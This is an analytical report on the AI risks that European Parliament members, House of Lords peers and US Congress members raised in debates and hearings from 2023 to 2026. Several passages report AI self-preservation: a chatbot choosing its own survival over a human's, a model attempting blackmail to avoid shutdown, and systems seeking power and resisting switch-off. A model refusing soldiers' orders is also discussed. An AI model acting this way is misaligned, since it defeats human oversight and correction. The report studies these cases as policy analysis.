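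Elżbieta Kruk (ECR) said scientists were warning of ever more powerful digital minds that even their creators could not fully control. The safeguards she then listed were bans on social scoring, biometric identification and subliminal manipulation, and labels on AI-made content. None of these would limit how powerful a system becomes or help anyone stop it. Francesca Donato (non-attached) pointed out that the Act left open the risk of AI developing out of control, and cited the call by more than 1,000 experts and entrepreneurs for a moratorium.

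Barry Andrews (Renew) quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on an "existential threat", then added that humans had committed genocide and built nuclear weapons without AI. Uhrík, who had worked on AI during his doctorate, said that a student had asked a Microsoft chatbot to choose between its own survival and a human's, and that it chose its own.

None of the five explained how a system would get out of control. Philippe Olivier (ID) forecast that machines would be a billion times more intelligent than all human brains by 2045, but he treated this as a reason to worry about Europe's weakness in technology.

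### The case against the rules, and the replies

Olivier gave the strongest warning about dependence in the June debate. He said Europe had missed every technological shift for 30 years and was becoming a "digital third world" that exports raw materials and talent and imports finished services. As a result, Europeans would be unable to control their own military systems, nuclear power stations or air traffic. He blamed the Greens' hostility to growth. Van Sparrentak, a Green, also worried about dependence, but she blamed large technology companies that use innovation as a pretext to escape regulation.

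Several members thought the Act itself would make Europe weaker. Axel Voss (EPP) called many of the proposals "driven by fear" and asked for lighter duties on small firms. Alessandro Panza (ID) warned of "regulatory bulimia". Vlad-Marius Botoş (Renew) said Europe was already behind and should avoid needless limits. In a written statement, Eugen Jurzyca (ECR) said the UK was regulating AI at a tenth of the cost. Dita Charanzová (Renew) compared AI to a hammer, which nobody would ban just because people sometimes hit their fingers. Anders Vistisen, speaking for ID, warned of censorship and said past rules had made technology companies remove too much speech.

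Supporters of the Act gave three answers. Benifei recalled that critics had once said rules would kill innovation, and that many of them now agreed rules were necessary. Margrethe Vestager, for the Commission, argued that people adopt technology they trust, so good rules would speed its use. Karen Melchior (Renew) said the text already helped developers, for example by giving open-source programmers room to experiment. None of them disputed a figure or a forecast, and the critics had offered few checkable ones.

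Tudorache, Hahn and Breyer used China as their example of a surveillance state that Europe must not copy, while Arba Kokalari (EPP) presented it as a rival that would write the rules for technology if Europe did not. Javier Zarzalejos (EPP) complained that colleagues mentioned China whenever they wanted to silence a legitimate concern about security.

### March 2024: the exceptions become the danger

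By March 2024 the final text allowed the police to use live facial recognition in listed cases, and members who had feared the technology now saw a threat in the law that permitted it. Cornelia Ernst (The Left) said that a long list of exceptions had hollowed out the Parliament's ban. Breyer described a Europe where cameras scan every face, a mix-up can get anyone arrested, and unscientific software accuses truthful people of lying to officials. He said the Act did not prevent such a state but regulated in detail how to introduce it. These speeches still describe AI failure scenarios, because the members faulted the law only for allowing harm that AI would cause.

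Clara Ponsatí (non-attached), a Catalan, said that Spain had already spied on Catalans with Pegasus, a much weaker technology, so nobody should assume that governments would use the exceptions in good faith.

More of the speakers now cited a recent event. Jean-Lin Lacapelle (ID) complained that the spokesperson of President Macron's party had circulated a fake video of the French politician Marine Le Pen speaking Russian. Christel Schaldemose (S&D) mentioned a chatbot that had guided children towards self-harm, a kind of scenario nobody had raised in June 2023. Vincenzo Sofo (ECR) accused Google of building an image generator so "woke" that it would not draw white men, and called AI a weapon for imposing an ideology. None of the 17 spoke of AI discriminating against minorities or of machines replacing workers, although Sandra Pereira (The Left) expected employers to use AI to exploit their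 staff further. Lagodinsky's wish to "control the future developments before they control us" was the closest any of them came to raising loss of control.

The transcript does not include the views of every member who wanted to speak. The presiding member took only five speakers in the "catch-the-eye" period, when members without a scheduled slot may ask to speak. Seán Kelly (EPP) protested that he had sat through the whole debate for nothing.

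### 2026: delay and fake nudes

The next large AI bill was meant to loosen the Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to postpone the duties on high-risk systems and cut unnecessary burdens. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the Parliament adopted its own version on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images.

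Kokalari, who in 2023 had urged colleagues to let the police use live AI against terrorists and kidnappers, was now one of the two lead rapporteurs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes her as telling entrepreneurs and engineers, in the plenary debate before the final vote in June 2026, that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". This pause applied to parts of the law. The pause discussed in 2023 was a halt to AI development, which Thierry Breton, then a member of the Commission, had rejected and Zarzalejos had told the chamber would not happen. The fear of overregulation, which eight of 55 speakers had voiced in June 2023, had become a main reason for a bill.

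Sexual deepfakes were the scenario that gained ground. No speaker mentioned fake sexual images in June 2023, and Vistisen came closest by discussing deepfakes alongside the protection of minors. After the committee vote in March 2026, Michael McNamara (Renew), the other lead rapporteur, described the ban on nudification apps as "something that our citizens expect of the co-legislators", in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. So the list of banned uses grew while the Parliament was delaying other duties. This suggests that members were still willing to regulate a harm that voters can picture and one ban can address.

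Kokalari and McNamara were speaking for a bill they had negotiated, and the Parliament's press service chose the quotations. The quotations are good evidence of how the bill's sponsors presented it, but much weaker evidence of what other members feared. The June 2024 elections had brought in many new members, so some of the change probably reflects the new membership.

Parliament was less united in the final vote than in March. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the result as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, over seven times as many abstentions as in March. The totals do not show whether the members who abstained thought the delay went too far or not far enough.

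## What do members of the House of Lords warn about?

In January 2026, members of the House of Lords warned mostly about people losing control of AI. Nine of the 12 members who spoke in the short debate on 8 January raised this risk, as did eight of the 10 who spoke in a second debate on 29 January. Only one of the 17 who spoke in a third debate on 4 June raised it.

The wording of the questions explains much of this. The January questions were about controlling advanced AI and pausing the development of superintelligence, while the June question was about whether the UK needs a general AI law. The counts exclude ministers and use the same generous standard as the European Parliament table.

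### Twelve speakers on 8 January

The table follows the order of speaking in Hansard. Crossbenchers are peers who belong to no party group.

| Speaker | Main scenario | What the speaker asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Fairfax (Conservative) | Superintelligence that nobody can switch off drives humanity extinct | A UK ban and an international prohibition |
| Lord Colgrain (Conservative) | Criminals use deepfakes and fraud, while firms lose confidence waiting for rules | A clear policy that also protects growth |
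| Baroness Kidron (crossbench) | The UK relies on foreign systems it cannot inspect or leave | British control of systems in defence, policing, health and democracy |
| Baroness Foster (non-affiliated) | AI toys and chatbots harm children, and nobody understands the most advanced systems | Regulation and international cooperation |
| Lord Goldsmith (Conservative) | Superintelligence overwhelms people | A prohibition until people know how to control it |
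| Baroness Bennett (Green) | Services that rely on AI fail | No specific measure |
| Baroness Browning (Conservative) | Harms arrive before the rules do, as with the internet | A timetable |
| Baroness Cass (crossbench) | Superintelligence passes a point of no return | Legislation |
| Baroness Ritchie (Labour) | AI that improves itself escapes control | News of planned rules |
| Baroness Harding (Conservative) | Advanced AI gets out of control | A commission on what AI ought to do |
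| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | AI agents break into networks, and systems protect themselves | Binding law and more training |
| Viscount Camrose (Conservative) | Competition rewards speed over safety | A shared definition of AGI and global standards |

Nobody mentioned lost jobs or surveillance, and only the minister mentioned discrimination. In the European Parliament in June 2023, surveillance had led the count.

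Fairfax's scenario had the most steps. In it, companies race each other and build machines that improve themselves, the machines become more intelligent than people, and "they simply would not allow us to pull the plug out". He thought superintelligence possible by 2030 and feared there might be only five years to act. Cass suspected there was less time. Fairfax didn't explain why a more intelligent machine would resist being switched off, the step a sceptic is most likely to question.

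As evidence, Goldsmith described an experiment in which, he said, a system built by the US company Anthropic responded to news of its shutdown by trying to blackmail the engineer in charge of it. Ritchie cited Anthropic's chief scientist, who had told the *Guardian* that humans might lose control when AIs become able to improve themselves without help.

Most of these speakers relied more on the authority of people who build AI than on explaining how it could go wrong. Cass put this most plainly: "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried." That is a sensible reason for a non-expert to pay attention, but it gives a legislator little to regulate. Goldsmith was the exception. He pointed out that the most advanced systems depend on chips made with a scarce supply of specialised machines and installed in huge data centres. He asked who should have access to the chips, and whether data centres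 should need emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

Clement-Jones described a large cyber-espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which AI agents ran the code that broke into organisations. People directed the campaign, so it is a case of misuse rather than loss of control. He distinguished it from the experiments in which, according to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, systems chose their own preservation over human safety.

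Foster distinguished intentional harm, which she hoped regulators could identify fairly easily, from unintentional or reckless harm, which is harder to detect. As examples of harm already happening, she cited talking teddy bears that no rule covers and young people who had taken their own lives after growing attached to chatbots. Cass shared this concern but said she was even more worried about superintelligence.

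### Kidron's account: control lost by design

Kidron agreed that AI systems becoming more powerful than their creators was a fundamental question, but disagreed about how people would lose control. In her account, AI becomes unsafe when private companies develop it for profit without accountability and governments then build it into infrastructure they can "neither inspect nor exit". She expected this to happen long before any dramatic accident or attack.

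Kidron's example was a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had given that week to Palantir, a US data company, for support with operational decisions. Each such contract makes it harder to change supplier. Eventually a department can't credibly threaten to leave, even if the supplier changes its terms or the risks grow. Kidron concluded that AI will evade control through bad design rather than sudden cleverness. She feared systems in which nobody is responsible, nobody sees what is happening and "no one can intervene in time".

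This structural scenario doesn't depend on any forecast of how capable AI will become, and vendor lock-in is already common, so it is easier to defend than Fairfax's. It also needs different remedies. Audits and the right to change supplier could help with the Palantir contract, which a ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect, but they would do little to stop a company in California from building a dangerous model.

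However, Kidron's examples support only part of her conclusion. If the British government can't inspect or switch off an American system, the UK has lost control of it, but the American company may still have control. The researchers use "loss of control" to mean that nobody can correct the system. Kidron's account meets that definition only if the supplier's staff also can't see clearly or act in time, and she gave no example of that.

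On 4 June, Baroness Antrobus (Labour) described the US strike in March 2026 on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which she said had killed more than 150 people, mostly schoolgirls. Many people blamed AI, but Antrobus blamed a targeting system that people had made "fast enough to make a failure to update the target database lethal". She said that at 1,000 decisions an hour nobody could check whether a target was legitimate. In her account, the people who run the system can't intervene in time, even though no machine pursues an aim of its own.

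### The government's reply, and the objection to it

Lord Leong replied for the government that AI is a general-purpose technology, so regulators should deal with most of it at the point of use. Under this approach, a hospital that uses a model to read scans answers to the medical regulator, and a bank that uses the same model to assess loans answers to the financial regulator. Leong said data protection and equality law already protect people when AI helps decide who gets a job or credit.

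Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this was not "giving a free pass to general AI developers". In the example, neither regulator holds the model's developer accountable for how it trained the model. Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He later said he personally thought a single bill covering everything would be very difficult because it might miss something.

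The objection is strong for the scenario most speakers had raised but weak for many others. If software unfairly rejects a job applicant, a regulator who knows the sector is probably the right person to hold the employer responsible. But if a model resists control while its developer is still testing it, there is no user yet to hold responsible. Clement-Jones also argued on 29 January that "you cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator". At that point, he said, people would have lost all ability to control it.

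Ministers pointed to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rather than to rules for developers. Leong said it had tested more than 30 models and was distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. Companies take part voluntarily. Kidron wanted the institute to have more autonomy and power.

On dependence, Leong said the UK sought resilience and strategic advantage, "not total self-reliance", because US companies are the main providers of the best models. The government had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere and set up a fund of about £500 million for British AI companies. Kidron objected that British firms had told her that US companies dominated discussions about the fund. The memoranda may secure access to good models, but Leong didn't claim that they let the government inspect the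 systems it relies on or stop using them, which had been Kidron's main concern.

### 29 January: should the world pause?

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath (Labour) asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). He quoted a December 2025 report from AISI, the government's own AI testing body. Like campaigners, AISI warned that unintended behaviour by AI could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

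Lord Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) gave the most complete set of scenarios in any of the three debates. A small group might use superintelligence to concentrate power and leave most people obsolete. A state, a company or the system itself might use live facial recognition to keep a repressive regime in place for generations. Superhuman hacking might seize power grids and banks, and easier design of pathogens might help terrorists. He also described two routes to a loss of control:

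- In an intelligence explosion, a system improves its own algorithms and designs better successors, so quickly that people can't intervene in time.
- In power-seeking, a system learns that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it reach its long-term goals, whatever those are, and acts on this.

The second route supplies the step missing from Fairfax's speech. A machine with a goal it can't achieve once it is off has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no hatred of people or instinct for survival. Strasburger's definition of misalignment was slightly narrow, since he spoke of systems whose goals somebody or something had changed. Researchers also worry about systems that had the wrong goals from the start.

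The Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium until people can build virtues such as wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely. But half of the ten speakers doubted that a pause was possible or wise. None of the five denied the danger. They disagreed with Hunt on these grounds:

- **Politics.** Baroness Neville-Jones (Conservative) thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the US would not regulate AI under President Trump and would probably obstruct others. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara (Labour) saw little chance of an international agreement, and hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.
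- **Enforcement.** Lord Tarassenko (crossbench) said a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Patel (crossbench) also said it would not work and preferred measured regulation alongside other countries.
- **Rivals.** Lord Markham (Conservative) feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West stopped. This is a warning against regulation, though an unusual one, because the harm he described would still come from AI.

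Tarassenko also questioned how close the danger was. He used a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1, comparable to an unskilled person, to level 5, better than everyone. A single-task system that predicts the shapes of proteins had already reached level 5, but general AI was still at level 1. This rating was out of date, as DeepMind first published the scale in 2023. Tarassenko expected the next generation of models to reach level 2, and wanted the government to start consulting on rules for it.

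Whether a pause could work depends partly on whether anyone can detect superintelligence being built. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, and Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Markham replied that nuclear weapons have spread even though they need huge, visible facilities. He believed that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be much easier to hide. Goldsmith had implied the opposite three weeks earlier, when he described scarce chips and massive data centres. His description fits the way companies train the most advanced models today, so al-Qaeda is unlikely to build one first. Markham's worry is more realistic for a finished model, which a thief could copy.

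Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, repeated that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. She said AISI was tracking capabilities that might help AI evade human control, but declined to speculate about legislation. She neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium.

The Lords also took oral questions on AI on 22 January, 26 January and 3 February, so the subject came up on five days in under four weeks. On 3 February Leong told the House that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Another peer, who asked what the government had done to help small AI businesses win contracts, said that most experts put AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, which also republishes debates. That remark and Bennett's speech on 8 January were the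 closest any peer came to dismissing the scenario.

### 4 June: an AI bill brings other harms

Lord Holmes of Richmond (Conservative) asked the government about the case for an AI law covering every sector. The 4 June transcript on Parallel Parliament shows a much wider range of fears.

| What the speaker feared | 8 January (12 members) | 29 January (10) | 4 June (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or extinction | 9 | 8 | 1 |
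| Cyberattack or sabotage of networks | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Weapons and war | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| AI companies using creative work without permission | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Chatbots or fake nudes harming people | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfair automated decisions | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lost jobs | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Deepfakes, fraud or false information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surveillance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
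| Harm from regulating AI or pausing it | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are small, so individual cells are debatable. The first row is the only one where reading one or two speeches differently would not change the overall picture.

Holmes began with young people who miss out on job interviews because software has rejected them, and who don't know that AI was involved. Lord Black of Brentwood (Conservative), the deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, said that AI companies routinely scrape publishers' work without consent or payment. He asked for a rule requiring the operators of crawlers, the programs that collect this work, to disclose who they are and why they run them. His speech shows how a speaker's own field can shape the scenario they describe. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd (crossbench), a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, used the legal profession to argue that every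 sector needs the same principles.

Only Lord Watson of Invergowrie (Labour) warned that humans would lose control of AI, which he said would happen when AIs can develop more AIs on their own. He also cited Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release, and argued that a company driven more blindly by profit might release such a model. By contrast, Lord Young of Acton (Conservative) noted that Anthropic had referred Mythos to AISI for a safety evaluation. He concluded that AI companies have a commercial reason to put safety first, and that more red tape would only favour large firms with compliance departments.

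Anthropic's behaviour alone can't settle whether binding rules are needed. Young's argument depends on most frontier developers acting as Anthropic did, while Watson's requires only one that doesn't. The case for binding rules is therefore stronger if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe than if the harm from each model is limited.

Lord Rees of Ludlow (crossbench), an astronomer, came closest to a middle position. He said that talk of human extinction "may be an exaggeration" and that he worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about a breakdown or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation or the internet causing a collapse that spread around the world. He said this would be hard to prevent because cybercriminals, unlike builders of nuclear weapons, do not need large, conspicuous facilities that inspectors can monitor.

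Tarassenko described a political failure. A future government could close AISI overnight because it is only a unit within a government department, so he proposed giving it independence by law. Baroness Uddin (non-affiliated) asked how the UK would keep control of valuable public data while companies such as Apple, Google and Palantir help manage it.

Several members asked why the government had changed its policy. Watson recalled that the 2024 King's Speech had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Lord Harper (Conservative) preferred to use existing regulators but still asked why ministers had dropped the promise. Lloyd answered that AI has many applications and that regulators understand their own sectors. Both points were already true in 2024, so she defended the new policy without explaining the change.

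### After June

The next day the Archbishop of Canterbury opened a general debate on AI's impact on human relationships and society (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords*, 2026). She described people who turn to chatbots for comfort when they are lonely or bereaved, chatbots that play out scenes of child sexual abuse and rape, and heavy users of AI who stop thinking for themselves. She feared most for trust, saying that the danger is not that people will believe anything but that "we will believe nothing", and that relationships can't form without trust in other people.

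Both speakers who followed her raised superintelligence, which her question had not mentioned. Lord Knight of Weymouth (Labour) warned that superintelligent systems might act outside human control and threaten the species. He also cited a survey of 1,000 boys aged 12 to 16 in which 26% preferred an AI companion's attention to human connection. Lord Waldegrave of North Hill (Conservative), a former science minister, expected some colleagues to accuse him of crying wolf and reminded them that "at the end of the fairy tale there is a real wolf". He warned of machines that design more intelligent machines, and of an open-source model of genetics that somebody might use to make a biological weapon.

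Waldegrave also made the most specific forecast about jobs, in the speech as printed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He cited a Barclays study's forecast that humanoid robots would take 70% to 90% of jobs in installation and repair, manufacturing, construction and warehousing within 10 to 15 years. Some peers raise loss of control without being prompted, so the wording of the question can't fully explain how often peers mention it.

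When peers asked about AI legislation at question time on 16 July, they raised copyright, schools, the workload of regulators and autonomous weapons, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Lord Houghton asked which body would be responsible for authorising AI in autonomous weapons, and the minister referred to Ministry of Defence guidance whose name she could not recall.

The government's position on developers stayed the same after a change of prime minister. In July, the House of Lords questioned the new administration about its decision to abolish the department responsible for AI (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). In September, Goldsmith asked in writing about international rules for superintelligence. The government acknowledged "serious risks" in its answer and again said that existing regulators should deal with most systems at the point of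 use (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### What was new since July 2023

The Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023, six weeks after the European Parliament's first debate. UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a general debate on the technology, its risks and approaches to regulation. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer and engineer, proposed it, and Clement-Jones was among the speakers. By January 2026 peers were debating a specific demand that governments stop one line of AI development.

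Some of the material peers cited was old. Fairfax, Goldsmith and Ritchie quoted the May 2023 statement on extinction. Strasburger cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers that Alexandra Geese had already used in the European Parliament, with the same comparison to air safety.

The cyber-espionage campaign of 2025, the MI5 warning, AISI's findings, Claude Mythos and Anthropic's blackmail experiment all came after July 2023. They gave peers evidence to cite besides the opinions of famous scientists, although most of the evidence for loss of control still came from laboratory tests. The campaign for a ban had also reached Parliament. Watson said that by June 2026 more than 100 members of both Houses had joined the campaign run by ControlAI, a group that opposes the development of superintelligence.

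### Why this chamber may talk this way

No published study seems to have tested why peers raise loss of control so often, so the explanations here are inferences. One possible explanation is that peers have no constituencies. Most are appointed for life and never face an election, so they have less reason to bring up a closing call centre and are freer to discuss a danger that may be years away or never arrive. This fits how rarely they warn about lost jobs.

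The form of the debates may matter more. A single peer can secure a question for short debate and choose its wording. Fairfax and Hunt had no text to amend, so they could ask about the largest danger they could think of, whereas Members of the European Parliament were about to vote on a list of uses. An October 2026 written answer from UK Parliament confirms how much depends on individual members. It lists the oral, urgent and written questions that peers can already use to raise AI, and says that the committee responsible for procedure has no plans for a regular AI slot.

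The three debates also involved only 32 members, who filled 39 speaking places. Six spoke more than once, including Clement-Jones, who spoke in all three. Those who chose to take part in January were probably more worried than the average peer, so the counts do not measure opinion in the House as a whole.

Members of the House of Commons have constituencies, so they are a useful check on the first explanation. MPs held their own debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government said a ban was not the right approach. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that in October the Welsh MP Ben Lake was also preparing to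 call for restrictions on superintelligence. Answering to voters doesn't stop MPs from raising the subject, so the freedom to choose the question looks like the better explanation.

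## What do members of the US Congress warn about?

In May 2023, senators warned mostly about faked voices, manipulated elections and lost jobs. By September 2026, members of both parties were also warning about AI systems that escape control, after models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The most common warning against regulation is that the US would lose to China.

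These findings are based on hearings, one roundtable, letters and press interviews. Floor speeches might lead to different findings, because no committee chair sets their subject. Letters and interviews also need to be considered separately, since staff may draft a letter and a reporter chooses which of a member's words to print.

### May 2023: fakes, elections and lost jobs

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is about 1,500 pages long, but one report that the chair submitted takes up more than 1,200 of them, so a word search would mostly find text that nobody spoke at the hearing.

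Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, opened with a recording that sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. He then listed harms that he said people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud with cloned voices. He said the loss of huge numbers of jobs was "perhaps the biggest nightmare".

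Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. His two concrete scenarios were about manipulation. The first drew on a research paper which found that a language model trained on the news a group reads can predict the group's survey answers. He warned that a campaign, a company or a foreign government could use those predictions to work out how to change voters' behaviour. In the second, a company trains a model on personal data until it can predict what will hold each person's attention. In both, Hawley explained how AI would lead to harm more fully than most speakers in the European Parliament did a month later.

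Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) said that when she and her staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, it sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. She also worried that AI companies would harm local newspapers by using their reporting without paying. Marsha Blackburn (Republican) had the same worry about musicians in Tennessee. Lindsey Graham (Republican) asked whether a drone could choose its own target, and Altman said it could. Chris Coons (Democrat) mentioned AI that impersonates loved ones or encourages people to harm themselves.

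Much of this worry came from experience with social media. Blumenthal, Graham, Coons and Richard Durbin, the Democratic chair of the full committee, all said Congress had dealt with social media badly and should not repeat the mistake. Graham described a mother who complains three times that people are using an app to bully her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. He blamed Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what users post. He wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, and he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke the companies' licences.

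Of the first six senators to question the witnesses, only Blumenthal mentioned human extinction. He quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, which turned an unfamiliar danger into one that senators already knew how to discuss. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus objected that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal thanked him and moved on. Two weeks later, OpenAI executives signed the public statement on extinction.

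### June 2024: one mention of existential risk

In May 2024 Senate Majority Leader Charles Schumer (Democrat) published a bipartisan plan for AI legislation after months of briefings with executives, campaigners and experts. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, the plan and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once, in a note that some people at one briefing feared severe harm while others were more optimistic. Senator Mitt Romney (Republican) told Roll Call that the US had done nothing to restrict uses of AI that could have existential or other serious consequences. He thought a law was unlikely that year because "we move as slow as molasses".

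The members who complained had different dangers in mind. Romney, Jack Reed (Democrat), Jerry Moran (Republican) and Angus King (independent) had proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, which are mostly cases of misuse. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat with a computer science degree, had signed the extinction statement. In an interview he pointed to a provision in a defence bill that would require a human in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, so that an autonomous system couldn't start a world war. Neither misuse nor the launch Lieu described requires an AI with its own goals.

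Roll Call suggested that the plan may have played down the risk because parts of the industry called it exaggerated. Montgomery, who testified for IBM in 2023, had said at one of Schumer's briefings that she did not consider AI an existential risk.

### September 2025: overriding the states

Several hearings in 2025 were about competition. Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that he and other executives now urged a hands-off approach. In 2023 he had supported Graham's idea of a licensing agency. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports sending a witness to each of two House hearings that spring, one on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap model had surprised the US, and one on AI rules in Europe and the American states.

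Republicans also tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. On 18 September 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee returned to the question of whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) records all thirteen members who spoke. The counts use the same generous standard as those for the two European chambers.

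| What the speaker feared | Republicans (6) | Democrats (7) |
|---|---|---|
| State or European rules holding back AI companies | 4 | 2 |
| Loss of creators' or inventors' rights | 3 | 2 |
| China taking the lead in AI | 2 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 0 |
| Harm to children | 0 | 5 |
| Deepfakes | 0 | 2 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 2 |
| Lost jobs | 0 | 1 |

Darrell Issa, the Republican chair, warned that about a thousand pieces of legislation in 50 states would subject companies to conflicting rules, so they would stop prioritizing new technology and China would catch up by copying. Adam Thierer, a witness who agreed with him, described the legislation as pending bills, which have no legal force.

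Lieu made a stronger case for a single national rule, although he had opposed the ban. He asked how a company with one model could cope if some states required no tests, another required tests in 27 areas and another in 35. Neil Richards, a law professor who had called broad preemption reckless, agreed that this would be very hard and said he would welcome a reasonable federal law. Issa accepted that Congress should not remove state laws without a replacement. The main disagreement was therefore about what should happen until Congress passed a law.

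Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that injured people would be unable to sue during that interval. Megan Garcia, who was in the room, was suing the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son took his own life. Her claim and others like it rely partly on common law, the rules that judges develop through cases. Johnson argued that a broad ban on state AI rules would also remove these common-law protections, returning families to "buyer beware" with a product they couldn't inspect. Issa replied that Congress could write the law to leave common law alone.

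Jamie Raskin (Democrat) named four families whose children had died or been harmed. He described only two of the cases as involving chatbots. Of the other children, one died in 2020 and another had bought a counterfeit pill online. Raskin partly blurred the distinction between harm from AI and harm from the internet in general.

No Republican at this hearing raised harm to children, but Hawley, also a Republican, had chaired a Senate hearing on chatbots and children two days earlier. According to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, Hawley accused AI companies of putting profit before safety and wanted victims to be able to sue, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, called for safety tests before release.

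The one member who raised loss of control, Kevin Kiley, was a Republican who wanted to stop California from regulating AI. He said many people believed that AI would reach a kind of "escape velocity" once it passed a threshold such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves. He thought this was a poor subject for experiments by individual states because the world would get only one chance to do it safely. He wanted federal money for research on making AI systems safe and keeping their aims in line with people's, because the companies had too little reason to do enough of it themselves. He also complained that his colleagues kept to familiar topics such as energy and water. Members of the Lords who feared loss of control usually asked for more rules, whereas Kiley wanted fewer state rules and some federal ones, such as incident reporting.

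The argument over state laws continued in January 2026, when House Democrats criticised Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, over the administration's campaign against AI rules in the states and abroad (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

### April 2026: eight members at a roundtable

A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" on 16 April 2026. It is unclear whether an official transcript exists. The members' words come from an Associated Press report, which Newsday carried and the Office of Rep. Dave Min also published as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

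| Member | What the member raised |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers may put sensitive government data into chatbots |
| William Timmons (Republican) | AI systems make pornographic images of real people |
| John McGuire (Republican) | A model prevents US forces from killing because it judges the act immoral |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | The administration's use of AI in the Iran war; energy use and the climate |
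| Dave Min (Democrat) | People feel the effects before Congress prepares, and there is "a revolution on our hands" |
| Maxwell Frost (Democrat) | Congress sets no limits, and in ten years "the house is on fire" |
| Eric Burlison (Republican) | No harm reported; he praised the industry and asked how districts could attract AI firms |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | People may be "engineering our own destruction" |

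These short extracts presumably come from a much longer conversation, so we can conclude little from the absence of a particular fear. Still, eight members raised at least eight different subjects, a wider spread than in any of the January debates in the Lords. They were not limited to a bill or a narrow question.

In McGuire's scenario, a machine refuses to do something violent that its users want, whereas in most accounts of misalignment a machine does something violent or deceptive that people didn't want. From the army's point of view, the refusal is still misalignment. But if the developer had deliberately built it in, the machine would be working as designed, and the dispute would be between the developer and the army over who decides. McGuire feared that AI would hold soldiers back, while Ansari, who also spoke about AI in war, was worried about how the government was already using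 it.

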